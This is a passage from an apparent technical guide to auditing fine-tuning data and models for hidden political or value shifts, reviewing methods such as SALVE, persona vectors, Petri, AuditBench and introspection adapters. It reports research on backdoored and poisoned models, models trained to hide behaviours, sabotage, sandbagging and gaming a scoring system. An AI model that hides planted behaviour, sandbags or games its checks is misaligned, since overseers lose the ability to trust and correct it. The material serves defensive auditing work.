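The first term is the entropy of the teacher's answers, meaning how unpredictable they are, and it doesn't depend on s. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions under s are from the teacher's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so no prompt can fit the data better than s* does.

Suppose the hidden prompt makes the teacher write a 7 at some position 60 per cent of the time and another digit 40 per cent, while a neutral prompt would make it 50–50. The average loss at that position is 0.673 with the hidden prompt and 0.693 with the neutral one. The difference, 0.020, is the KL divergence. It is far too small to notice in one list, but it adds up over 10,000 lists.

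The argument assumes that the answers are a fair sample of what the teacher would write. In practice, researchers filter the answers and use sampling settings that favour likely tokens, so the best-fitting prompt may not be exactly the original. The larger problem is that nobody can try every possible prompt. SALVE addresses this in three steps.

The method starts with a soft prompt. A training program can't adjust the words of an ordinary prompt by small amounts, so the researchers replaced the system prompt with 128 vectors of the kind the model uses to represent tokens. They adjusted these vectors to reduce the loss on the data and left the model's weights unchanged.

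The resulting soft prompt fits the data well but is unreadable. To translate it into text, the researchers left it in place and asked the model to repeat its system prompt. This works surprisingly often, although the model sometimes returns a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.

Beam search makes the translation more reliable by building it one sentence at a time. In each round, the model generates 16 possible next sentences for each of four unfinished prompts. The program measures the loss on 256 training examples with each of the 64 candidates as the system prompt, then keeps the four with the lowest loss. After about 12 rounds, it returns the prompt with the lowest loss from any round.

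The main test used number lists that Qwen2.5-7B generated under a hidden system prompt giving it a love of cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Each method was run five times per animal. SALVE returned a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also translates soft prompts, came second with 7. Six methods that searched directly over the words of the prompt never named the animal and mostly returned gibberish. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts and was shown their scores, never named it either. The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's prompts, so SALVE achieved about three quarters of the true prompt's reduction.

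(The beam search made no difference to that headline. A simpler version that sampled complete translations and kept the best one also scored 18 out of 20. The beam search helped in the harder tests.)

SALVE also found the hidden prompt and named the animal in lists that barely changed the Llama models trained on them. A positive result therefore shows that something shaped the data, but doesn't necessarily mean that training will shift the model. Llama's resistance offers only limited reassurance, because the models did pick up the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens.

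When the lists are diluted with neutral numbers, SALVE starts to name the animal at about the point where the student starts to prefer it. The result was much the same whether the neutral numbers came from a random generator or an unprompted teacher.

The search did much worse when the bias came from a steering vector and there was no hidden prompt to recover. Only 22 of 108 runs produced a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, a prompt naming it was among the candidates, but the search selected one that fitted the data better, so an auditor should read the rejected candidates too. Some of the 22 successes would be hard to use, because the researchers counted any mention of the right animal and an auditor wouldn't know which word mattered. One prompt recovered from eagle data repeatedly lists eagles, owls, falcons and hawks, and one from dog data is a question about whether all dogs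 should be neutered.

Selected preference pairs are closer to ordinary training data. The researchers used the log-linear score to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs that would encourage either sycophancy or misalignment, then ran SALVE on five models. One LLM read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the training would change, and another checked whether any guess was right. The success rate, averaged over the models, was 0.65 for sycophancy and 0.75 for misalignment. For randomly chosen pairs, the rate was almost always zero.

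These averages include some poor results. One prompt that SALVE recovered from the sycophancy data on Llama scored 0.1. It reads, in full, "It's me, a friend. I've got the best movie for you." In one control run, SALVE returned an empty prompt, and the LLM still guessed sycophancy in 4 of 10 attempts, presumably because sycophancy is a common fault in language models. An auditor who uses an LLM to interpret recovered prompts needs to know what it guesses when the prompt gives it no information.

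A single prompt can describe only the most prominent effects of a file, and the recovered prompts sometimes include invented details (one sycophantic prompt includes a digression about carbohydrates). Nobody has yet reported using SALVE on a politically slanted file. Given the right-leaning economics answers, it might well return an instruction to argue like a free-market economist, which would be accurate but wouldn't mention prisons. The auditor could then give the starting model that instruction and ask it about prisons. This step worked well in the animal tests, where the recovered prompts made the model name the animal 88 per cent of the time. But the economist instruction that Graham and colleagues wrote by hand changed tone more than ideology, so the step may be less reliable for politics.

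### Scoring the data against a suspected stance

An auditor who already suspects a particular slant can measure the data against it directly. The simplest way is to describe the stance in a system prompt s and see how much that prompt raises the probability of each training answer. For preference pairs, this is the log-linear score. For plain answers, it is

u = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

Suppose an answer about taxes has a log-probability of −210.0 with no system prompt, −208.8 with a libertarian one and −209.0 with a socialist one. The scores are 1.2 and 1.0. Both are positive, probably because any political prompt makes talk of policy more likely, so the useful measure is the difference between them, 0.2. If this difference averages 0.2 across 200 answers, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is about 0.07 and the libertarian lean is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing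 the result with a control dataset then shows whether ordinary economics answers lean the same way.

The evidence for these scores comes mostly from using them to build datasets. Ye and colleagues, for example, used u to pick examples that would teach an unwanted behaviour. This shows that a high total can cause a shift, but not how often an innocent file would also get a high total.

A persona vector does a similar job inside the model. To make one, researchers average the model's activations over answers that show a trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used such vectors to identify training data that would give a model the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

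d = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here v is the persona vector, a stands for the activations, y is the training answer, and y′ is the answer the model would give before training. If the training answer scores 2.0 along the vector and the model's own answer scores 1.7, d is 0.3. We subtract the model's own score because training on answers it would already give changes it very little. Skipping this step saves time but flags examples that would have little effect.

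For a political audit, v could be the difference between conservative and progressive answers on criminal justice. If a file of economics answers had a high average d, training on it might shift the model's views on crime. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the published tests, which covered other traits.

Influence functions get at the same question through the model's gradients. Choose a number φ that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right-wing option on a set of test questions. The influence of a training example z is approximately

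I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. ∇φ is the direction in which the behaviour increases fastest. H describes how the loss curves, and corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇φ = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (−3, 2). If we ignore H, then I(z) = −(−6 + 2) = 4, which is positive, so training on the example strengthens the behaviour.

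Kowal and colleagues combined the two ideas by using the activation along a persona vector as φ. They also showed that replacing H and some other terms with the simplest possible values gives roughly the projection formula for d. Projection is therefore a faster approximation to an influence calculation. On 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, projection took 142, and projection without the subtraction took 57.

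To test the rankings, they mixed benign examples half and half with bad medical advice, insecure code, wrong mathematics or objectionable opinions. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. An LLM judge scored the retrained model as less "evil" in every case, and the methods that needed less computation often did about as well as the full influence calculation. This is good evidence that the methods can sort the examples within a file, but the experiment didn't test whether they can forecast how far the whole file would move a model.

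Influence functions normally need a model that has already trained on the data, so an auditor has to do a trial run first or accept scores from the untrained model. The random-number experiment by Long and Paulo suggests that untrained scores identify the numbers that push towards a trait but mostly miss those that push against it. Using the scores to make the model favour elephants worked poorly, but using them to mask the 27 per cent of numbers that most favoured elephants cut the share of answers naming one from 17 to 3 per cent. For an audit, it is more useful to find the data that pushes towards a trait, though this result comes from one small model and a question about animals.

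Scores computed on a small model to save compute may not apply to a large one. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that which examples cause the most depends on the model.

### Adding the data's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed the prediction of unintended effects as a research task in its own right, which they call Data2Behavior. Their method needs no persona vector. It runs the starting model on the training examples, records the activations at the last token of each, and averages them into one vector h for each layer. It then adds this vector to the activations while the model answers the test questions:

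ã = a + α · h

where α sets the strength. If the data contain a faint signal in favour of Ronald Reagan, it should be present in the average, and adding the average should make the model name Reagan more often. The training data were ordinary-looking answers with a hidden preference, much like those that Draganov and colleagues used to test filters. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each target.

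| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword filters and an LLM judge predicted nothing for any of these. The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were very close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but indicated only a mild preference, whereas training produced a near-total one. The New York forecast was badly wrong.

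A control helps explain the New York result. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also made the model stop naming New York, in that case almost completely (0.8 per cent). So the biased data may have favoured New York slightly, as the method predicted, while something else about the training outweighed that effect. The forecast was still wrong about the model users would get, which had stopped naming New York.

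Choosing α is a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which an auditor can't do without already knowing the result of fine-tuning. With eight Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.4 per cent at α = 1, 21.0 per cent at α = 2 and 2.4 per cent at α = 3, where the model begins to produce nonsense. This breakdown also limits how large a shift the method can predict, which may explain the low forecast for Reagan.

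Some of the predicted change may also come from disturbing the model in any way. A separate test of unsafe answers used harmless training data that discussed safety. Adding the average (α = 2) raised the unsafe rate from 40.75 to 47.25 per cent, but subtracting it (α = −2) also raised the rate, to 48.0 per cent. If the data's content were responsible, one of these should have lowered the rate. The results were more convincing when the data didn't mention safety, with rates of 52.1 per cent after adding and 40.35 per cent after subtracting. An auditor should therefore always run the method in both directions.

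Subtracting the average activations of a control dataset would probably also help, because the vector h contains everything the examples have in common, including language, length and format. For the right-leaning economics file, subtracting the average for the balanced file would leave something much closer to the slant itself. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, and they tested only files in which every example carried the preference, which is why as few as four examples were enough to predict a rise for Reagan. In a mixed file, the clean examples would dilute the average.

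### Which forecast to use

The methods differ most in the access they need and in whether the auditor has to suspect something first.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Must the auditor know what to look for? | Tested on political or moral stances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot preview | The model's answers | A few prompts per question | Only which questions to ask | Yes, in ten areas outside economics |
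| LLM that reads the file | The data only | A few prompts | No, though guessing alone scored 50% in the test | Tested on behaviours such as self-harm advice |
| SALVE | Weights and gradients | About 1.5 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model | No | No; animals, sycophancy and misalignment |
| Average activations | Activations | 7 to 12 minutes on one GPU | Only which questions to ask | Barely; whether Reagan is the model's favourite leader |
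| Score against a named stance | Probabilities of whole answers | Two or more readings of each example | Yes | Not as a forecast |
| Persona-vector projection | Activations | 1 to 2.5 minutes per 1,000 examples | Yes | No; "evil" and sycophancy |
| Influence functions | Gradients, usually after a trial run | About 20 minutes per 1,000 examples | Yes | No; "evil" and sycophancy |

Few-shot prompting is the only method here with a substantial test on political stances, and it missed most of the right-leaning shift. Customers of a closed fine-tuning service can normally use only two of the methods, few-shot prompting and having an LLM read the file. With open weights, an auditor can also use SALVE or projection. SALVE is the best option when the data have no readable meaning and nobody knows what they might teach. Projection is suitable when the auditor has a large file and suspects something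 specific.

The alternative to all of these methods is to fine-tune a test copy of the model. Wang and colleagues' method took between a tenth and just over a quarter of the time needed for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning Qwen3-14B took only 28 to 42 minutes, less than a typical SALVE run on a model half the size. When the dataset has a few hundred examples and the auditor can train the model, a trial run is more direct than any forecast and often quick enough. Forecasts are more useful when the main run is expensive, when there are dozens of candidate files to compare, or when the auditor needs ideas about what to test.

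Whichever method the auditor chooses, they should write down the forecast before training starts, including the topic, direction and rough size of the expected shift. A general worry about conservative bias would fit almost any result, so the forecast should be specific enough that tests of the trained model could disprove it, such as "Views on sentencing will move right by at least 0.1."

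## How to test the trained model for a hidden shift

The auditor can check the forecast by comparing how three models answer the same questions: the original, a suspect model trained on the suspect data, and a control model trained with the same settings on the control dataset. Each pairwise comparison allows a different conclusion.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Suspect and original | The model has changed, but the cause could be anything in the training |
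| Control and original | This kind of training changes the model even without the suspected influence |
| Suspect and control | The suspected influence had an effect |

Suppose the original model agrees with 40 per cent of statements calling for tighter immigration rules, the suspect model with 52 per cent and the control model with 50 per cent. Users will see a 12-point rise, but the suspected influence accounts for only 2 points of it, so replacing the suspect file with a clean one would fix very little. If the figures are instead 40, 41 and 33, the suspect model looks almost unchanged because the slant in its data offset a 7-point fall that ordinary training would have caused. An auditor who compared only the original and suspect models would miss the slant.

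The control model is just as necessary for the other tests in this section, because most of them also raise alarms about clean models.

### Stance questions far from the training topic

The basic test is to ask the trained model the same stance questions it was asked before training, including some on subjects far from the dataset's. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers also changed its answers in eight everyday categories, including holiday planning and food.

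Testing topics beyond the two or three main ones matters most when other data dilutes the slanted examples. When Graham and colleagues mixed each economics file with an equal amount of generic data, the left-leaning model still shifted significantly in all ten areas outside economics, but the right-leaning model shifted significantly in only two. An auditor who picked three of those ten areas at random would have a 47 per cent chance of missing both of the right-leaning model's shifts (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8). With five areas, the chance falls to 22 per cent.

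A conditional shift, or backdoor, is harder to find. Draganov and colleagues trained models to favour Catholicism when the user's message hinted at Ronald Reagan. They then asked the same 50 questions with no cue, with an unrelated context ("robotics" or "jazz"), in the context of the United States, and with Reagan's name. The models named Catholicism most often after Reagan's name, but they also named it more often in the American context than in the unrelated ones. An auditor therefore doesn't have to guess the exact cue. Repeating the stance questions in a dozen varied contexts gives some chance that one will be close enough to reveal the shift, though it takes a dozen times as many queries.

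### Asking the model about itself

The auditor can also question the model directly. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite thing, their loyalties, and what they should remember to mention or not to mention. GPT-5 then read each model's answers together and judged whether anything seemed unusual. It flagged all four models with an unconditional preference for Reagan every time, but it also flagged the clean control model 30 per cent of the time.

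With that false alarm rate, a single verdict means little. If 10 of 100 models are poisoned, the test flags those 10 and 27 clean ones. Repeating the test on both the suspect and the control model is far more informative. If the judge flags the suspect in all ten runs and the control in three of ten, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000.

There are also reasons to doubt the perfect catch rate. The only control was an unpoisoned Gemma-3, but the suspects included two GPT models and OLMo-2. If "unpoisoned" means the original Gemma and not a copy trained on clean answers, the control doesn't rule out that the judge was reacting to brevity. The poisoned data taught the models to be very brief, and a one-word answer to a question about loyalty may look odd whatever the word is. The judge's instructions, as printed, also describe the model under audit as Gemma. If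 the judge got the same instructions for GPT-4.1, a mention of OpenAI could have looked suspicious.

The judge was much worse at working out what was wrong. It recognised a steered preference in 10 per cent of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, 60 per cent for Gemma and none for OLMo. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40 per cent of the GPT-4.1 audits, 30 per cent of the Gemma audits and none of the others. A flag is therefore a reason to ask more stance questions, but it is little help in identifying the shift.

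Models are also poor at describing their own changes. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked publicly available fine-tuned models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in particular areas. The models were right between 13 and 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Asking a model for a preference, such as its favourite leader, is probably more useful than asking whether its preferences have changed.

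In a variation on direct questioning, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues. This can get past a habit of declining to express opinions, but it wasn't possible with the two GPT models, which did not let the auditor control how the answer begins. The judge flagged all of OLMo's completions, 60 per cent of Gemma's and 40 per cent of the control's. The high false alarm rate is to be expected, since any model that finishes that sentence must name a loyalty.

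### Automated interviews with Petri

Petri is an open-source program that uses one model to test another. As Anthropic describes it, each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. An auditor model then holds a conversation with the target model based on that instruction. The auditor can set the target's system prompt, simulate tools and their results, write the beginning of the target's answers, or go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on criteria such as how concerning the target's behaviour was.

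Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make it harder for the target to detect that it is being tested. The version documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes over 170 seeds.

In the audits by Draganov and colleagues, Petri hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the control. The table compares Petri's "needs attention" score (0 to 10) with the results of direct questioning.

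| Model | Direct questioning: flagged, ordinary preference | Direct questioning: flagged, conditional preference | Petri score, ordinary preference | Petri score, conditional preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Clean control (Gemma-3) | 30% | 10% | 6.4 | 6.4 |

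(These Petri scores come from its default instructions.)

When the preference was conditional, direct questioning did much worse on every model except Gemma. Even for Gemma, the judge never identified a backdoor from the answers to direct questions, and no explanation in this round mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The control's flag rate was 30 per cent in one round and 10 per cent in the other, so an auditor should measure it in each round.

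Draganov and colleagues also told Petri's auditor model what to look for. When they asked it to probe for favouritism towards people, countries or ideologies, the poisoned Gemma scored 2.2 for unusually positive sentiment and the control scored 1.0, but the other three models stayed at 1.0 or 1.1. When they asked it to probe for conditional behaviour, the clean control got a higher backdoor score (4.8) than two of the four models that had a backdoor (2.3 and 3.3).

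Petri works much better when the difference between models is large. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used it to compare ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, and the "concerning" score separated the two almost perfectly. The paper also notes that Petri's developers found absolute scores to be unstable across the default seeds, while relative scores remain informative. The control's 6.4, for example, would look like a reason for concern on its own.

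All three models should get the same seeds, judge and background material. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can change with the context it receives. For an audit of political stances, the seeds should prompt ordinary conversations about policy, since the default seeds are mostly designed to find other kinds of misbehaviour.

### How often auditing agents find a planted behaviour

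*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two are political: scepticism towards AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is a strong concern for animal welfare, which leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals.

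The researchers taught each behaviour to some models with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and to others with 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

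The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone. Giving it transcripts from Petri lowered this to 30.9 per cent, because it relied too heavily on them, asked about a third as many questions of its own, and followed false leads such as self-preservation. The transcripts still helped the agent identify some behaviours, including a tendency to agree with users when they were wrong.

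The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and return all the results to the agent:

- Raw text continuation, in which the target continues a passage outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0 per cent.
- Writing the user's next message, a task that can reveal what sort of users appeared in the training data, raised it to 53.2 per cent.
- Started answers raised it to 51.6 per cent.

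The same techniques barely changed the agent's success rate when it had to write the prompts itself.

Having the model write the user's message could be especially useful for finding conditional shifts. One of the 14 behaviours was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When models with this behaviour wrote user messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent the cue, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Draganov and colleagues did not try this on their Reagan backdoor, where the cue would be harder to recognise because they had removed explicit references to Reagan from the training prompts.

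The political results depended heavily on the tool. For one model trained on documents about its opposition to AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while raw text continuation with a helper revealed it in 15. But a model trained on documents that describe its behaviour can simply reproduce them. Neutral-looking data such as economics answers doesn't describe a view on prisons, so the results for models trained on conversations are a better guide. For the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

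A model with an accidental shift hasn't been trained to hide it, so it should be easier to audit than the benchmark's models. But those models were trained on thousands of examples to show the exact behaviour the agent was looking for, while a hidden value shift may be a weak side effect on a subject the training data doesn't cover.

Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results don't show how often an auditing agent would raise a false alarm. An agent that always submits ten guesses will also submit ten about a benign model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. That is encouraging, but there were only five models, and the saboteurs were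 not trained to conceal what they were doing.

### Reading the difference in activations

With the weights of both models, an auditor can look for a shift without knowing what to ask. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

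δⱼ = mean over the texts of [ h_after(j) − h_before(j) ]

where h stands for the activations in the model's middle layer. Differences specific to one text mostly cancel in the average. What remains is a change that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it is reading.

They read the result in two ways. They insert δ into a prompt whose pattern makes the model repeat a word, and see which words the model predicts. They also add δ to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. They tried both on a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number lists. The predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and with δ added to the activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about a "cozy cat coffee". This matters to an auditor because nothing in the number lists would have suggested asking about cats. However,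 the evidence comes from a single model, the only open one they found with a reliable preference of this kind.

Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. With the readings and no questions, it did so for 82 per cent. An agent without the readings managed only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. All 33 models had been narrowly fine-tuned, so again there is no false alarm rate.

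The method could also help an auditor who no longer has the exact model that fine-tuning started from. In tests on models trained to believe false facts, comparing the fine-tuned model with an earlier version from before its chat training worked about as well as comparing it with the exact starting model.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples slightly better by always representing baking a little. When Minder and colleagues replaced that part of the activations with the original model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

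The main weakness is therefore that the traces fade when the training data is more varied. Adding one web text for every ten training documents made them much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy to interpret.

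Diluting the fine-tuning data may weaken the trace faster than the shift. The agents failed when the data was mixed with an equal amount of other data, but the left-leaning economics model of Graham and colleagues kept about half its shift after the same dilution. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and data were different. Still, finding no trace in a model trained on mixed data does not justify skipping the stance questions.

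For a slanted economics file, the reading might reveal only that the file is about economics. As with forecasts from average activations, subtracting the control should help:

δ(suspect) − δ(control) = mean of [ h_suspect − h_control ]

The original model cancels out, along with whatever the two files have in common. In a toy case where the first number represents economics and the second represents support for free markets, δ might be (0.8, 0.3) for the suspect and (0.8, 0.1) for the control. Subtracting gives (0, 0.2), which leaves only the suspect's extra support for free markets. Minder and colleagues did not test this subtraction on political data, and it would require training each model several times.

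### Training an adapter to report what changed

Models may hold more information about their own training than they give when asked. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter to draw it out. They first fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one set of added weights, A, to work with all of them by minimising

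−log p( yᵢ | x, W₀ + Fᵢ + A )

averaged over the copies. Here x is a general question about the model's habits, yᵢ is a correct description of copy i's behaviour, W₀ is the original model and Fᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behaviour. Only A changes during this training. Since the same A has to produce a different description for each copy, it must make use of whatever Fᵢ has changed. A further round of training with preference pairs favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

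The auditor then adds the adapter A to a new fine-tuned version of the same original model and asks the same kind of question. On the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time, and the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues report a 53 per cent success rate for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for raw text continuation with a helper, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

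The adapter also worked on models quite unlike those used to train it. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed the missing refusals at least once in seven of them, but it never revealed the cipher. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 when the model answered without the adapter. It never revealed the goal behind all of those behaviours, which was to get a high score.

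False alarms are the main problem. Shenoy and colleagues report that when a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to make it claim some of them anyway. They measured this for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Two models that sandbagged claimed to do so in 33.0 per cent of answers, but models that didn't sandbag also claimed it in 15.8 per cent. One such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model sandbags, which should raise an auditor's estimate from, for example, 10 per cent to about 19 per cent.

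An auditor needs several clean models to measure how much the rate of false claims varies, but Shenoy and colleagues had no benign fine-tuned versions of Llama 70B to use as controls. Training the adapter on benign models as well may reduce false alarms, but in their tests it also lowered the rate of correct reports on the benchmark from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent.

Yoshida and colleagues tested adapters on accidental side effects of fine-tuning, which are closer to an ordinary covert value shift. They took 213 public fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and measured how much each model's compliance with harmful requests had changed. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. Their improved design processes the original model's activations separately from the changes caused by fine-tuning, so it can use those changes directly.

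| What was new to the adapter | Qwen3-14B: adapter | Qwen3-14B: always the commonest answer | Gemma-3-12B: adapter | Gemma-3-12B: always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | 72.6% | 64.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| The model and the category | 56.3% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The lower row is the realistic case for an auditor who doesn't know what has changed, and there the adapter's advantage for Gemma is less than one point. The new categories included political persuasion and elections, but with only 20 test prompts. Those prompts measured whether the model would help with harmful political requests, so its own views could shift far to the left or right without changing its score.

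### Which tests have been tried on politics

Stance questions have by far the best record of the tests on this list, because they are the only one researchers have used to measure political shifts from neutral-looking prose across many subjects. Researchers have mostly tested the other methods on finding a favourite leader, a deliberately trained political behaviour or something unrelated to politics. Graham and colleagues are releasing their training data and test questions, so other researchers could train an open model on the economics answers and check whether activation differences or an adapter reveal its views on prisons.

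| Test | Access needed | What it can detect | Known failure | Tried on political or moral shifts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance questions far from the training topic | Answers | Size and direction of a shift on the topics asked about | Misses topics nobody asked about and cues nobody tried | Yes, in ten areas outside economics |
| Direct questioning | Answers | That something is unusual | Flagged the clean control in 10–30% of audits; weak on most conditional preferences | Only a preference for Reagan, and for Catholicism after a cue |
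| Started sentences | Control over how the answer begins | Preferences a model would not normally volunteer | Flagged the clean control in 40% of audits | The same two preferences, on open models only |
| Petri | Answers | Large differences in behaviour | Barely separated poisoned models from the control | The same two preferences |
| Investigator agent with a helper model | Answers; raw text input for the best tool | Specific planted behaviours | Little gain on the hardest models; no false alarm rate | Planted opposition to AI regulation, loyalty to Russia and concern for animals |
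| Activation differences | Weights of both models | The theme of a narrow dataset, sometimes a hidden preference | Fades when the training data is mixed | Not on a political stance |
| Introspection adapter | Weights, plus many models with known behaviours to train it | Learned behaviours, described in words | Many false alarms; weak on unfamiliar categories | The same planted behaviours; also compliance with harmful political requests |

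## How to find the cause, repair the model and report the result

Once the suspect and control models differ by more than noise can explain, the auditor can look for the cause by changing one feature of the training data at a time and retraining the original model on each version. The auditor can use influence scores to choose which examples to change first, but can only confirm that a change removes the shift by retraining. This takes little compute for small files. Graham and colleagues trained 16 versions of Gemma-3 in a total of about 1.3 GPU-hours.

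### Tracing the cause by retraining

The simplest test is to repeat the fine-tuning with part of the data replaced by matched control examples, because removing data without replacing it would also reduce the number of training steps. If the file arrived in eight batches, replacing each in turn takes eight runs per seed. Replacing half the batches, then half of whichever half was responsible, and so on, takes only three runs per seed, but it assumes that one batch causes the shift by itself.

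Two further runs separate the effect of tone from that of hidden signals. First, a model unrelated to both teacher and student rewrites every answer, keeping the arguments and the tone. This should remove any signal of the kind *Subliminal Learning* found in number lists, because those preferences passed only between related models. The same model then writes a second version with the same arguments in a plain tone. The auditor compares the two rewrites because the plain version differs from the original file in both tone and writer.

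Suppose a contractor's economics file, a quarter of which is about tax, has moved a model's views on policing by −0.20 relative to the control. These invented figures show possible results of the runs under three causes, if differences of about 0.03 are noise.

| Training data | Cause: slanted tax answers | Cause: tone | Cause: hidden signal from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
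| Tax answers replaced with control answers | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated model's rewrite, same tone | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Unrelated model's rewrite, plain tone | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Replacing a quarter of the file weakens the shift a little whatever the cause, so the auditor should look for a drop of well over a quarter. Real causes also overlap, so a result of −0.10 in the third row would suggest that the teacher's signal and the readable text each contributed about half.

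The third row can mislead because a rewrite keeps the teacher's choice of content. In the experiments with hidden preferences for countries and leaders, that was enough to preserve much of the preference. If the shift survives a rewrite, the auditor should have the unrelated model answer the questions without seeing the old answers. For preference pairs, a quicker check is to assign the preferred and rejected labels at random. If the shift disappears, it came from the labels and not from the text.

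Graham and colleagues swapped the tone of their economics files from academic prose to a ChatGPT tone. With the right-leaning content, this cut the shift on criminal justice from −0.32 to −0.11 but barely changed the shifts on the environment (−0.25 and −0.24) and education (−0.21 and −0.22). An auditor who had tested only criminal justice would have attributed most of the effect to tone.

The measured effect of tone also depends on the test. On the scored answers, the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning models, averaged over ten areas, was 0.40 with academic prose and 0.29 with the ChatGPT tone. When the models had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option, the gap was 0.61 with academic prose and 0.56 with the ChatGPT tone. The ChatGPT tone therefore reduced the slant in what the models wrote by about a quarter, but the slant in what they chose by less than a tenth.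 Some of the apparent effect of tone may come from how openly a model expresses a view, or from how the judge reads it.

### Accident or attack

These runs can show which answers caused a shift, but they say very little about why someone wrote them, and the arithmetic is unkind to accusations. Suppose 1 in 100 contractors would slant a file on purpose, and 1 in 10 of the rest would produce an equally slanted one out of habit. Among slanted files, the share that someone slanted deliberately is

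0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

These rates are made up, and nobody knows the true ones. But as long as unintentional slant is much more common than sabotage, even a clearly slanted file is more likely to be an accident.

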